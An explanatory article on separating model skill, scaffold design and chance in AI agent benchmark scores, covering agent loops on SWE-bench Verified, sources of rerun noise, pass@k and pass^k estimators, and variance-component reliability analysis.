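# Separating model skill, scaffold choices and chance in AI agent evaluation results

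## What an agent's score is made of

An AI agent is a language model working inside software that lets it take actions. The software gives the model a task, carries out the commands the model outputs, returns the results, and repeats this until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading each one, and usually report the percentage of tasks solved. That percentage depends on the model, the surrounding software and luck, although readers tend to credit it to the model alone. The same agent seldom gets exactly the same score twice on the same tasks.

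Engineers call the surrounding software a scaffold or a harness, and the two words overlap. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but acknowledges that in many products "harness" means everything except the model. "Scaffold" can be used just as broadly. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for something different, the infrastructure that hands out the tasks, records the steps and grades the results.

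Here, "model" includes the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. A configuration is one model in one scaffold with one fixed set of settings. An attempt is one try at one task. A run is one attempt at every task in the benchmark, and a rerun is another run with nothing changed.

Four benchmarks appear often in this research. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, which the agent must resolve by editing the code. OpenAI, which helped create it, now considers it unsuitable for measuring the newest models, but much of the evidence on scaffolds and chance still comes from it. GAIA consists of questions that require web search and reasoning. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, such as compiling a program or fitting a statistical model. In tau-bench, the agent handles customer service,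 such as an airline's, by querying a database and talking to a simulated customer.

### One repair task through the loop

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a sound task. A function named kernS, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable, kern, before giving it a value. The agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code, but not the tests. One test checks that kernS now returns the right expression for that input, and others check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The attempt counts as a success only if every test passes.

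*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs the cycle. An attempt at the kernS bug would go roughly as follows. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and their descriptions, a note on the working directory, and the bug report. The model's reply contains a tool call, such as a search of the code for "kernS". The scaffold runs the search, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model has no memory between calls, so it works only from what the scaffold includes each time. Later replies call tools to, in turn, open the file, edit it so that kern always has a value, and try the input that used to cause the crash.

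In Codex, the loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. In mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, it ends when a command prints a completion marker (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). The tests then run on the edited code, and a closing message that announces a fix does not add to the score by itself.

Whoever builds the scaffold makes a decision at almost every one of these steps, including which tools to give the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent offers only the bash command line, while Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, along with long system prompts (the standing instructions). *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an older research scaffold, also called SWE-agent, that shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time and runs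 a syntax checker on each edit. If the model gets the indentation wrong while repairing kernS, SWE-agent discards the edit and returns the error at once. With only bash, the broken line stays in the file until a later command fails because of it.

Scaffolds also differ in how they handle a prompt that grows too long for the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call. SWE-agent shrinks every tool result except the last five to a single line. Claude Code replaces older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost. mini-SWE-agent trims nothing, so an attempt stops when the history no longer fits. The same model, reading SymPy's source in large chunks, could therefore run out of room in one scaffold and carry on in another.

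A scaffold's retry rules also affect the score, because without them a misplaced bracket in a command would fail the task. When the model produces a malformed command, SWE-agent returns an error message and requests another reply until it gets a valid one. mini-SWE-agent likewise feeds formatting errors and command timeouts back into the conversation.

Limits on steps, tokens, time and money also affect the score. Anthropic's documentation describes a small repair that takes four turns of the loop: run the tests, read the files, edit and retest, report. A cap of two turns would have stopped the agent before the edit. The score also depends on what the scaffold does when the agent reaches a limit. Yang and colleagues allowed four dollars per task and then submitted whatever edits existed, so an agent that had fixed kernS but was still double-checking could pass. If the scaffold had submitted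 nothing, the same work would have counted as a failure.

A score's denominator also depends on which attempts and tasks the evaluators count. Liu and Han grade attempts that hit a limit like any others but exclude attempts lost to infrastructure faults. Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models.

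The best-known example of how much the scaffold can matter dates from August 2024, when OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% (about 8 tasks) in an early scaffold to 28.3% (about 85 tasks) in one called CodeR. The early scaffold had no loop. A search program picked out files that resembled the bug report, and the model wrote its repair in a single reply. Part of the range therefore reflects the benefit of having any loop, which makes it a poor guide to the gap between two mature scaffolds. The figures also came from leaderboard entries rather than a designed experiment.

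### Where chance enters

A rerun of the kernS attempt with nothing changed will probably take a different course. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of such differences by the layer of the system where they enter, beginning with the model's choice of words.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and pseudo-randomly draws one token. If token i has score z_i, its probability is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The lower T is, the more the probability is concentrated on the top-scoring token.

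One sampled token can change the rest of an attempt. Suppose it determines whether the agent's first command searches for kernS or reproduces the crash. The two commands return different output, so the next prompt differs, and so do the probabilities of all later tokens. One attempt might end in a one-line fix and the other in a rewrite that breaks an old test.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores varied between reruns even with T set to 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. Willison (2025) quotes engineers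 at Thinking Machines Lab who identify varying server load as the main reason that model services give different outputs for identical inputs.

Differences in hardware have a similar effect, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) observes that users often have no control over them. People who run their own servers can avoid the problem if they accept slower generation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that slows generation by about a third on average. Customers of commercial model services usually don't have this option.

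The agent's environment also varies between runs. Web pages change between GAIA runs. The simulated customer in tau-bench is itself a language model, so it may phrase a complaint differently or mention the booking number sooner, and lead the agent to act differently. SWE-bench Verified runs each task in its own container (an isolated software environment), but Liu and Han still had to drop eight of its tasks because verifying them requires a public web service.

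The model itself can also change. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name, and that services reselling access may supply copies stored at different numerical precision. Strictly speaking, the result is a different model, but a tester who doesn't know about the switch will attribute the changed score to chance.

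Finally, conditions on the machines running the tasks can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes containers that the system killed over a momentary spike in memory use. It also reports, without a formal measurement, that pass rates seemed to drift with the time of day, probably because the model service responded more slowly at some hours. Slow responses use up an attempt's time limit even though the model works as well as before. The memory ceiling is a setting and so belongs to the configuration, but whether a spike hits it during a particular run is chance.

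A rerun reveals only the sources of score variation that change between runs. Ten reruns in one afternoon on one server will capture the variation from token sampling very well, but they will miss most of the effect that a provider's update or a redesigned website might have on the score next month.

### Three questions that share one number

A company choosing a coding agent wants to know which complete system solves the most tasks. If a model happens to suit its scaffold unusually well, that counts in the system's favor, since the company will use the two together. A researcher tracking progress in language models wants to know which model is better whatever the scaffold, so the same good fit distorts the result. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) puts the choice between these questions at the start of any evaluation, because it determines which variation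 counts as signal and which as error. Both the company and the researcher would also like to know whether repeating the test would give the same score.

Repeating the test measures only how much the score varies by chance. A system can score close to 60% on every run, and its model may still drop several places in the ranking when all the models are tested with a different scaffold.

The SWE-bench website's full leaderboard compares systems of every kind, while its separate "Bash Only" board compares models on equal terms by running them all in mini-SWE-agent. Using one scaffold is an improvement because if it added the same number of points to every model, it would not change their ranking. But the Bash Only board ranks models by how well they work with a plain command line, and a model that benefits more than others from elaborate file tools could rank higher with a scaffold that provides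 them.

In this invented example, models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks in two scaffolds, X and Y, and each of the four configurations runs twice. The entries are percentages of tasks solved, with the average of the two runs in brackets.

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64, 68 (66) | 51, 49 (50) | 58 |
| Model B | 50, 54 (52) | 57, 55 (56) | 54 |
| Average | 59 | 53 | 56 |

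Averaged over the two scaffolds, model A scores 58% and model B scores 54%, so the main effect of the model is 4 percentage points. Averaged over the two models, the score is 59% with scaffold X and 53% with scaffold Y, so the main effect of the scaffold is 6 points.

If the model and scaffold effects simply added up, A in X would score the overall average plus half of each lead: 56 + 2 + 3 = 61. It scores 66. The extra 5 points are the model-scaffold interaction, the part of the score that depends on the pairing. The same subtraction gives −5 for A in Y, −5 for B in X and +5 for B in Y, so A does better in X and B does better in Y.

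Rerun noise is measured from the gap between the two runs in each cell, which is 4, 2, 4 and 2 points. Squaring each gap, halving it, averaging the four results and taking the square root gives the standard deviation for a single run: √((8 + 2 + 8 + 2) / 4) = √5, or about 2.2 points.

Now suppose that a leaderboard lists only one entry per model, in whatever scaffold the submitter happened to choose. There are four possible leaderboards.

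| Entries listed | Scores | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| A in X, B in X | 66, 52 | A leads by 14 |
| A in X, B in Y | 66, 56 | A leads by 10 |
| A in Y, B in X | 50, 52 | B leads by 2 |
| A in Y, B in Y | 50, 56 | B leads by 6 |

Two of the four boards put B first, although A is better on average. One of those two runs both models in the same scaffold, so using a common scaffold doesn't prevent a reversal. None of the four shows A's true average lead of 4 points. The board that runs each model in its best scaffold (A in X, B in Y) is the right one for a buyer, and for anyone who defines the better model as the one that can reach the higher score, but it shows A leading by more than twice its average lead.

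Chance can also change which model leads. With A in Y and B in X, a leaderboard built on each configuration's first run would show A ahead by 51 to 50, while one built on the second runs would show B ahead by 54 to 49.

The full table shows that the best system is A in X, which beats the runner-up by 10 points, with noise of about 2. Deciding which model is better is harder, even with every cell filled. If each configuration had been run only once, we couldn't tell whether the 5 points of interaction came from a real fit between model and scaffold or from a lucky run. A's average lead is also based on only two scaffolds, and A leads by 14 points in one and trails by 6 in the other. Adding a third scaffold in which B led by 8 would reduce that average to zero.

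## Counting repeated attempts: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent attempts the kernS bug five times and fixes it three times. Its success rate on that task is 60%, and averaging this rate over all tasks in a benchmark gives pass@1, the expected share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Extra attempts make pass@1 more precise but don't change what it measures, so a score averaged over five runs is still pass@1.

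Evaluators can also use the same attempts to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks, and they are equal when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level while pass^k falls or stays level, so the same agent can look excellent or poor depending on which figure its developer reports.

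### From code generation to customer service

pass@k comes from research on writing short programs, where a computer can check many answers cheaply. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that turned line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++. In each trial, the system compiled one candidate program and ran it on a few public tests. It then had to submit a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. Their "success rate at B" was the share of problems for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. It rose from about a quarter with only the most probable translation to 44.7% with 100 trials. These trials were steps in an ordered search, so they weren't independent attempts in the sense used here.

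Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the modern form of pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested an early OpenAI model, also named Codex, on 164 short Python problems and drew 200 independent answers to each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer and 70.2% with 100. One problem shown in the paper had a success probability of 0.005 per answer. The chance of at least one success in 100 answers is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%, so even a problem that the model almost always fails adds a good deal to pass@100.

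A company can't handle the same customer service request eight times and keep the best result, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The best agent tested used GPT-4o and solved 61.2% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The customer's request and the shop's database were the same in every attempt. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably began with the customer's wording.

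### Estimating both measures from n attempts

Let n be the number of attempts at a task and c the number that succeeded. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n attempts, where C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!). Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. (Either count is zero if there aren't enough attempts of that kind to fill a group.) The estimates for the task are therefore:

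pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's figure is the average of these estimates over tasks.

For the kernS example, n = 5 and c = 3. With k = 2, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. One pair has two failures, three have two successes, and six have one of each. The estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3.

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Each group contains k different, independent attempts, so if the task's true success probability is p, each group has probability p^k of being all successes and (1 − p)^k of being all failures. The expected fractions of all-success and all-failure groups equal these probabilities.

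Putting the observed rate of 0.6 straight into the probability formulas counts too many double successes and too many double failures. It gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2 and 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2, the same values as drawing the two attempts with replacement. Five of the 25 possible ordered pairs then contain the same attempt twice, so their two results always match.

The shortcut would be exact if we knew that p was 0.6, but we know only that three of five attempts succeeded. The next table shows what happens when an evaluator repeats the five-attempt experiment many times with a true p of 0.6, and therefore a true pass^2 of 0.36.

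| Successes in 5 attempts | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^2 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.408 |

When k is 2, the shortcut overstates pass^2 by p(1 − p)/n on average, which here is 0.24/5 = 0.048. It understates pass@2 by the same amount, so it averages 0.792 when the true value is 0.84. More attempts shrink the bias, but Chen and colleagues found that for pass@k some of it remained even when n was more than five times k. If two laboratories use the shortcut to test the same agent, the one that makes more attempts will therefore tend to get a higher pass@k and a lower pass^k.

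The unbiased formulas need at least k attempts per task, so five attempts aren't enough to estimate pass^8 without further assumptions. With exactly k attempts, a task's pass@k estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, while its pass^k estimate is 1 only if all of them did. These estimates are still unbiased, but they can't take values between 0 and 1, which is why Chen and colleagues generated more than k answers per task.

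### Equal averages can hide opposite agents

Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 50% when one has a 50% chance of solving each task and the other always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Half always solved, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |

As k increases, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of solving, and pass^k approaches the share that it never fails. For the agent with a 50% chance on every task, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k approaches 0%. For the agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both measures stay at 50% for every k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes pass@k as nearing 100% and pass^k as falling to 0% by k = 10, which fits only the agent with a 50% chance on every task.

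Real results can be much closer to the latter. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, ran two open-weight models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, three times each on SWE-bench Verified in the same command-line scaffold. Both solved 56.7% of tasks on average. With three runs, pass@3 is the share of tasks solved at least once, pass^3 is the share solved every time, and the difference is the share solved in some runs but not others. The bottom row shows what these figures would be if every task had the same 56.7% chance of being solved in each run.

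| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Solved only sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 65.4% | 47.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 24.0% |
| Same chance on every task | 56.7% | 91.9% | 18.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B solved more tasks at least once than the other model did, but fewer in all three runs. The two models differ by only a few points, and both models' results are very far from the bottom row. Most tasks were solved in all three runs or in none.

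For this reason, raising a benchmark's average score to the power k underestimates pass^k when tasks differ in difficulty and k is at least 2. Raising each task's success rate to the power k and then averaging always gives a larger number than averaging first. GPT-4o's average score on tau-bench's retail tasks is 0.612, and 0.612^8 is about 2%, far below the measured pass^8 of nearly 25%. Calculating pass@k from the average score gives a result that is too high for the same reason.

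Several guides encourage this mistake. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) defines pass^k as (c/n)^k and calculates that an agent with a 70% success rate has a 34.3% chance of handling three flight rebookings in a row. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) repeats the formula and the example. Anthropic points out that success rates differ between tasks, but shortly afterwards cubes a 75% success rate to get 42%.

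Their arithmetic is right for a single task whose true success rate is known. It is also right for unrelated requests from three customers, if each is drawn at random from the same mix of easy and hard ones. The chance that the agent handles all three is then the cube of its average success rate, and an airline might well want that number. But pass^k concerns the same task attempted k times, and a hard request remains hard on every attempt.

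pass@2 is the probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds, and pass^2 is the probability that both do, so the difference between them is the probability that exactly one succeeds. This equals the expected flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs. In Magnuson and colleagues' data, it is 12% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, even though the two models' average scores are identical.

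### Reach, consistency and the choice of an answer

pass@k describes an agent's reach: which tasks it can solve if it has several chances. A user benefits from that reach only if something can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with a further-trained version of Codex. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one answer. With 100 answers and the benchmark's own tests to pick a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the answer to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5%. Only about 7 of the 40 extra points survived without the tests.

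Kulal and colleagues had avoided this problem by letting the system use public tests to choose an answer, then grading that answer with hidden tests. An agent repairing kernS doesn't see the grading tests either. It could write its own tests, or a programmer could review five proposed repairs, but poor tests may lead the agent to choose a bad repair, and reviewing takes time. A pass@5 score doesn't account for selection errors or review time.

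A large enough k also makes weak agents look good. Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and illustrates this with a six-sided die, where the chance of rolling at least one six is 17% with one throw and 84% with ten. Brooker accepts the measure where tasks are simple, checking is reliable and no person has to sort through the failures. In those conditions, the cost grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially.

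pass@k is also useful for diagnosis. Anthropic advises that when a leading model never solves a task in 100 attempts, the task or its grader is usually broken. Comparing pass@k with pass@1 can also show what kind of improvement a change has brought. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after additional reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks in five areas. Its average success rate rose in every area, by between 4 and 15 points. But at k = 5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass@k already included zero, and at k = 20 the two versions scored almost the same. The estimates of pass^k, meanwhile, were higher after training. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. The interval doesn't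 rule out a small gain in reach, and they warn that pass@k puts no limit on what further training could achieve.

pass^k describes consistency, but it falls for two reasons. An agent that never solves half of the tasks has a pass^k of at most 50%, even if chance plays no part in its results. A low pass^8 alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is erratic. Reading it beside pass@8 does, because the gap between them is the share of tasks on which eight attempts would give mixed results.

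Neither measure separates the model from the scaffold, because the result of every attempt depends on both. Settings such as temperature also affect the scores. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers, which helps when only one has to be right. An evaluator could therefore raise an agent's pass@100 and lower its pass@1 by changing the temperature, without retraining the model.

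A scaffold can turn pass@k into pass@1. If it makes three independent attempts at each task and always picks a correct one if there is one, its pass@1 equals the pass@3 of the same model with the original single-attempt scaffold. What counts as one attempt depends on the evaluator's definition, so a multi-attempt score in a launch announcement isn't comparable with another model's single-attempt score.

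### Tests and leftovers mistaken for attempts

The pass@k formula is meant to take the number of attempts, n, and the number that succeeded, c, but it also returns a score when given other counts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation code that set n to the number of unit tests in the grading suite and c to the number that passed. If one agent's program passes 4 of 10 tests and another's passes 2 of 5, this code reports a pass@5 of 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second. Both passed 40% of their tests, and the second scores higher only because its test suite is shorter. Under the usual rule that a repair must pass every test, each agent's single attempt failed.

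Unit tests can't substitute for attempts because they all run on the same program. One mistake may make several tests fail together, and nobody can submit only the part of the program that passed. In a small trial on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, Jiang and colleagues found that an agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task.

It is unclear how common the error is. Jiang and colleagues call it current practice, but the faulty code they present comes from their own framework, CodeBench. They report that, in tests with simulated agents, the error inflated scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their name for the corrected measure, "reliability@k", is misleading because the measure is still the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

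In their test with real models, two of the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with system prompts that gave the agent different names. On ten programming problems, with eight attempts at each, the two agents' correctly computed pass@5 scores were 0.988 and 0.793. That gap is equivalent to about two of the ten problems, so it is weak evidence of how large such scaffold effects usually are.

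Attempts may also not be independent. El Filali and Bedar warn that files left over from one attempt may help the next, and that a full disk or an exhausted request limit may cause several attempts to fail together. If the agent's third attempt at kernS starts in a folder that contains the repair from its second, the two successes should count as only one. The formulas will still produce an estimate, but both it and its margin of error will be wrong.

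### How uncertain the estimates are

Repeated attempts at one task provide no evidence about tasks that the agent hasn't tried. Milletarì and Kundu account for this with a hierarchical model, in which attempts are grouped within tasks. Each task has its own success probability, p, drawn from a distribution with variance τ², and each attempt at the task then succeeds with probability p. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is:

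τ² / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × N)

The left-hand term reflects which tasks happened to be in the benchmark, and the right-hand term reflects chance within the attempts. Making more attempts shrinks only the right-hand term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this by simulating 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points when used as an estimate for the wider population of similar tasks. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. If the only question is how well the agent does on those 20 tasks, the left-hand term drops out and the standard error is 2.0 points, so 2.5 is too large.

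For pass^k, they derive the variance of the unbiased estimate for a single task. It depends on how many attempts, r, two randomly chosen groups of k have in common:

variance = sum over r from 1 to k of [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k))

Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k. The true p is unknown, so the evaluator substitutes the observed rate. For the kernS example, with three successes in five attempts and k = 2, the term for r = 1 is 0.6 × (0.216 − 0.1296) = 0.052 and the term for r = 2 is 0.1 × (0.36 − 0.1296) = 0.023. They add up to 0.075, and the square root of this, 0.27, is the standard error. It is almost as large as the pass^2 estimate of 0.3.

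An estimate from a single task is very imprecise, but averaging over many tasks reduces the error. Over 500 tasks like this one, the standard error from chance alone would be 0.27/√500, or about 1.2 points. Evaluators should calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task before averaging, for the same reason that they shouldn't raise the average score to a power. To generalize to other tasks, they must also include the variation in pass^k between tasks, as with the average success rate.

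The method is unreliable when the observed success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If all five attempts fail, the observed rate of zero gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent were certain to fail the task every time. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 20% on the task would fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

### Two agents or two attempts by one

Two agents can solve different tasks by chance alone, though developers sometimes conclude from this pattern that the agents have different strengths. If two identical agents each have a 50% chance of solving every task, then after one run each, about a quarter of the tasks will have been solved only by the first agent and another quarter only by the second. Together they will have solved about 75%, but two runs of either agent would be expected to solve just as many.

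Magnuson and colleagues define pass_X@k (the X stands for "cross") to make this comparison properly. It is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds when k different agents make one attempt each, averaged over tasks. For agents A and B, with n attempts by each at a task and c_A and c_B successes, the estimate for that task is:

pass_X@2 = 1 − (n − c_A)(n − c_B) / n²

This resembles the biased shortcut for pass@2, but it is unbiased here because the two attempts come from different agents, so no attempt can be paired with itself.

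A mixed pair needs to beat the better agent's pass@2, which has the same budget of two attempts. If A fails a task with probability a and B fails it with probability b, the mixed pair fails with probability ab, which is never more than the average of a² and b². The mixed pair therefore always at least matches the average of the two agents' own pass@2 scores, and so the weaker agent's score, whether or not their strengths differ in any useful way. It beats both scores only if each agent is better than the other on enough of the tasks. In Magnuson and colleagues' experiment, an agent with a debugger in place of a command line was paired with the command-line version, and the pair did not beat the better agent's pass@2.

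## A statistical model that divides a score among model, scaffold and chance

An agent's chance of solving a task depends on how hard the task is, which model and scaffold the agent uses, and how well these suit one another. With enough results, a statistician can estimate how much each contributes to differences between scores. The invented example with models A and B did this by subtraction, but percentage points can't be added reliably near 0% or 100%. If a better model adds 20 points and a better scaffold adds 15, a configuration scoring 70% would reach 105% with both.

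Statisticians avoid this problem by using log-odds. If p is the probability of success, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A 50% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0, a 73% chance to 1, an 88% chance to 2 and a 95% chance to 3. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any number of effects can be added. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance by 12 percentage points but a 95% chance by only 2.

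### The terms of the equation

Hardy and colleagues write the log-odds that a model in a given scaffold solves a given task as a sum of seven terms:

log-odds = b + T + M + S + TM + TS + MS

The values in this table are invented, for one model attempting the kernS bug in one scaffold.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b | The average level across all tasks, models and scaffolds | 0.2 |
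| T | How easy this task is for every configuration | +0.5 |
| M | How much better this model is than the average model | +0.4 |
| S | How much better this scaffold is than the average scaffold | +0.1 |
| TM | The model's particular strength on this task, perhaps because it knows SymPy well | +0.3 |
| TS | The scaffold's particular strength on this task, here a weakness | −0.2 |
| MS | How well the model and scaffold suit each other across all tasks | +0.2 |

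The terms add up to 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% chance of success. The equation represents the role of chance in a particular attempt with a residual, a random number drawn from a fixed bell-shaped distribution (the logistic) with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The attempt succeeds if 1.5 plus the residual is above zero.

To measure how much models differ in general, the analyst assumes that the M terms of all the models come from a normal distribution centered on zero, and estimates its variance, var(M). This variance and those of the other terms are called the variance components. A large var(S) means some scaffolds are better than others for every model, while a large var(MS) means the best scaffold depends on the model.

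A simpler version in *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) leaves out TM and TS and uses task features, such as the project a task comes from, to explain part of the task's difficulty.

### Reliability depends on the claim

Educational testers have long had a similar problem, since an exam mark depends on the student, the questions and the examiner. Lee Cronbach and colleagues addressed it with generalizability theory, which they set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) and which Robert Brennan later covered in the textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001). Its central quantity is a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1:

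reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

The signal is what the tester wants to measure, and the error is everything else that could change the result. A reliability coefficient of 0.5 means that half of the variance in the measured scores is error.

Hardy and colleagues apply this to agents. When the aim is to rank models, and every model attempts the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds, the signal variance is var(M) and the error variance is:

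var(TM)/t + var(MS)/s + var(residual)/(t × s)

The terms T, S and TS are absent because they raise or lower every model's log-odds equally. MS counts as error because it can change the ranking.

When the aim is to rank complete systems, each a model in its own scaffold, MS counts as signal instead. The signal variance is then var(M) + var(S) + var(MS), and the error variance is (var(TM) + var(TS) + var(residual))/t.

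Suppose var(M) is 1, var(S) is 0.3, var(MS) is 0.5, var(TM) and var(TS) are both 1, and var(T) is 4. Each model attempts 100 tasks once, in one scaffold. Reliability then differs greatly between claims, even though the amount of testing is the same.

| Claim | Signal | Error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| This system is better than that one | 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| This model is better, with all models in the same scaffold | 1 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
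| This model is better, with each model in a different scaffold | 1 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| This model's skill is above a fixed threshold | 1 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

When the models run in different scaffolds, S no longer cancels, so a model can lead because its developer built a better scaffold. The threshold claim is the least reliable because anything that shifts all the scores together, such as an easy set of tasks, can push a model past the threshold without changing its rank. When Hardy and colleagues fit the equation to real leaderboards, they also find a wide gap between the reliability of system rankings and that of model rankings.

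A reliability coefficient depends on the group of models being compared as well as on the test. If the models were more alike, with a var(M) of 0.25, the coefficient for ranking them in a shared scaffold would fall from 0.65 to 0.32, even with the same test. The coefficient also doesn't show whether the benchmark measures anything worthwhile, since a test could rank models consistently by how many of its answers they had memorized.

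### The limit that more tasks cannot lift

Adding tasks is the usual way to make a benchmark more precise. In the error variance for ranking models, it shrinks the two parts that have t in the denominator but leaves var(MS)/s as it was. With unlimited tasks, the reliability therefore approaches:

var(M) / (var(M) + var(MS)/s)

If var(M) is 1 and var(MS) is 0.5, the ceiling is 1/1.5, or 0.67, with one scaffold, 0.80 with two and 0.89 with four. The ceiling for one scaffold is also the correlation we would expect between the models' scores in two different scaffolds if the number of tasks were unlimited.

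In the example, 100 tasks in one scaffold gave a reliability of 0.65. Using 1,000 tasks would take ten times as many attempts and raise the reliability only to 0.66. Dividing the original 100 attempts per model among four scaffolds, with 25 tasks in each, would raise it to 0.83.

This calculation assumes that the scaffolds resemble a random sample of those the claim covers. Four variants of mini-SWE-agent would probably favor the same models, so they would provide little more evidence than one scaffold. The calculation also requires a good estimate of var(MS), which is difficult when a benchmark has results from only two or three scaffolds, as those in Hardy and colleagues' main dataset do. Having few models also makes estimates imprecise. With five models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

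### Rerun noise and the choice of tasks

Milletarì and Kundu's formula for the uncertainty of an average success rate has one part for the choice of tasks and one for chance within the attempts. It follows from the law of total variance, by which the variance of a single attempt's result at a random task equals the variance in success rates between tasks plus the average variance within a task.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold called R2E-Gym. It solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs.

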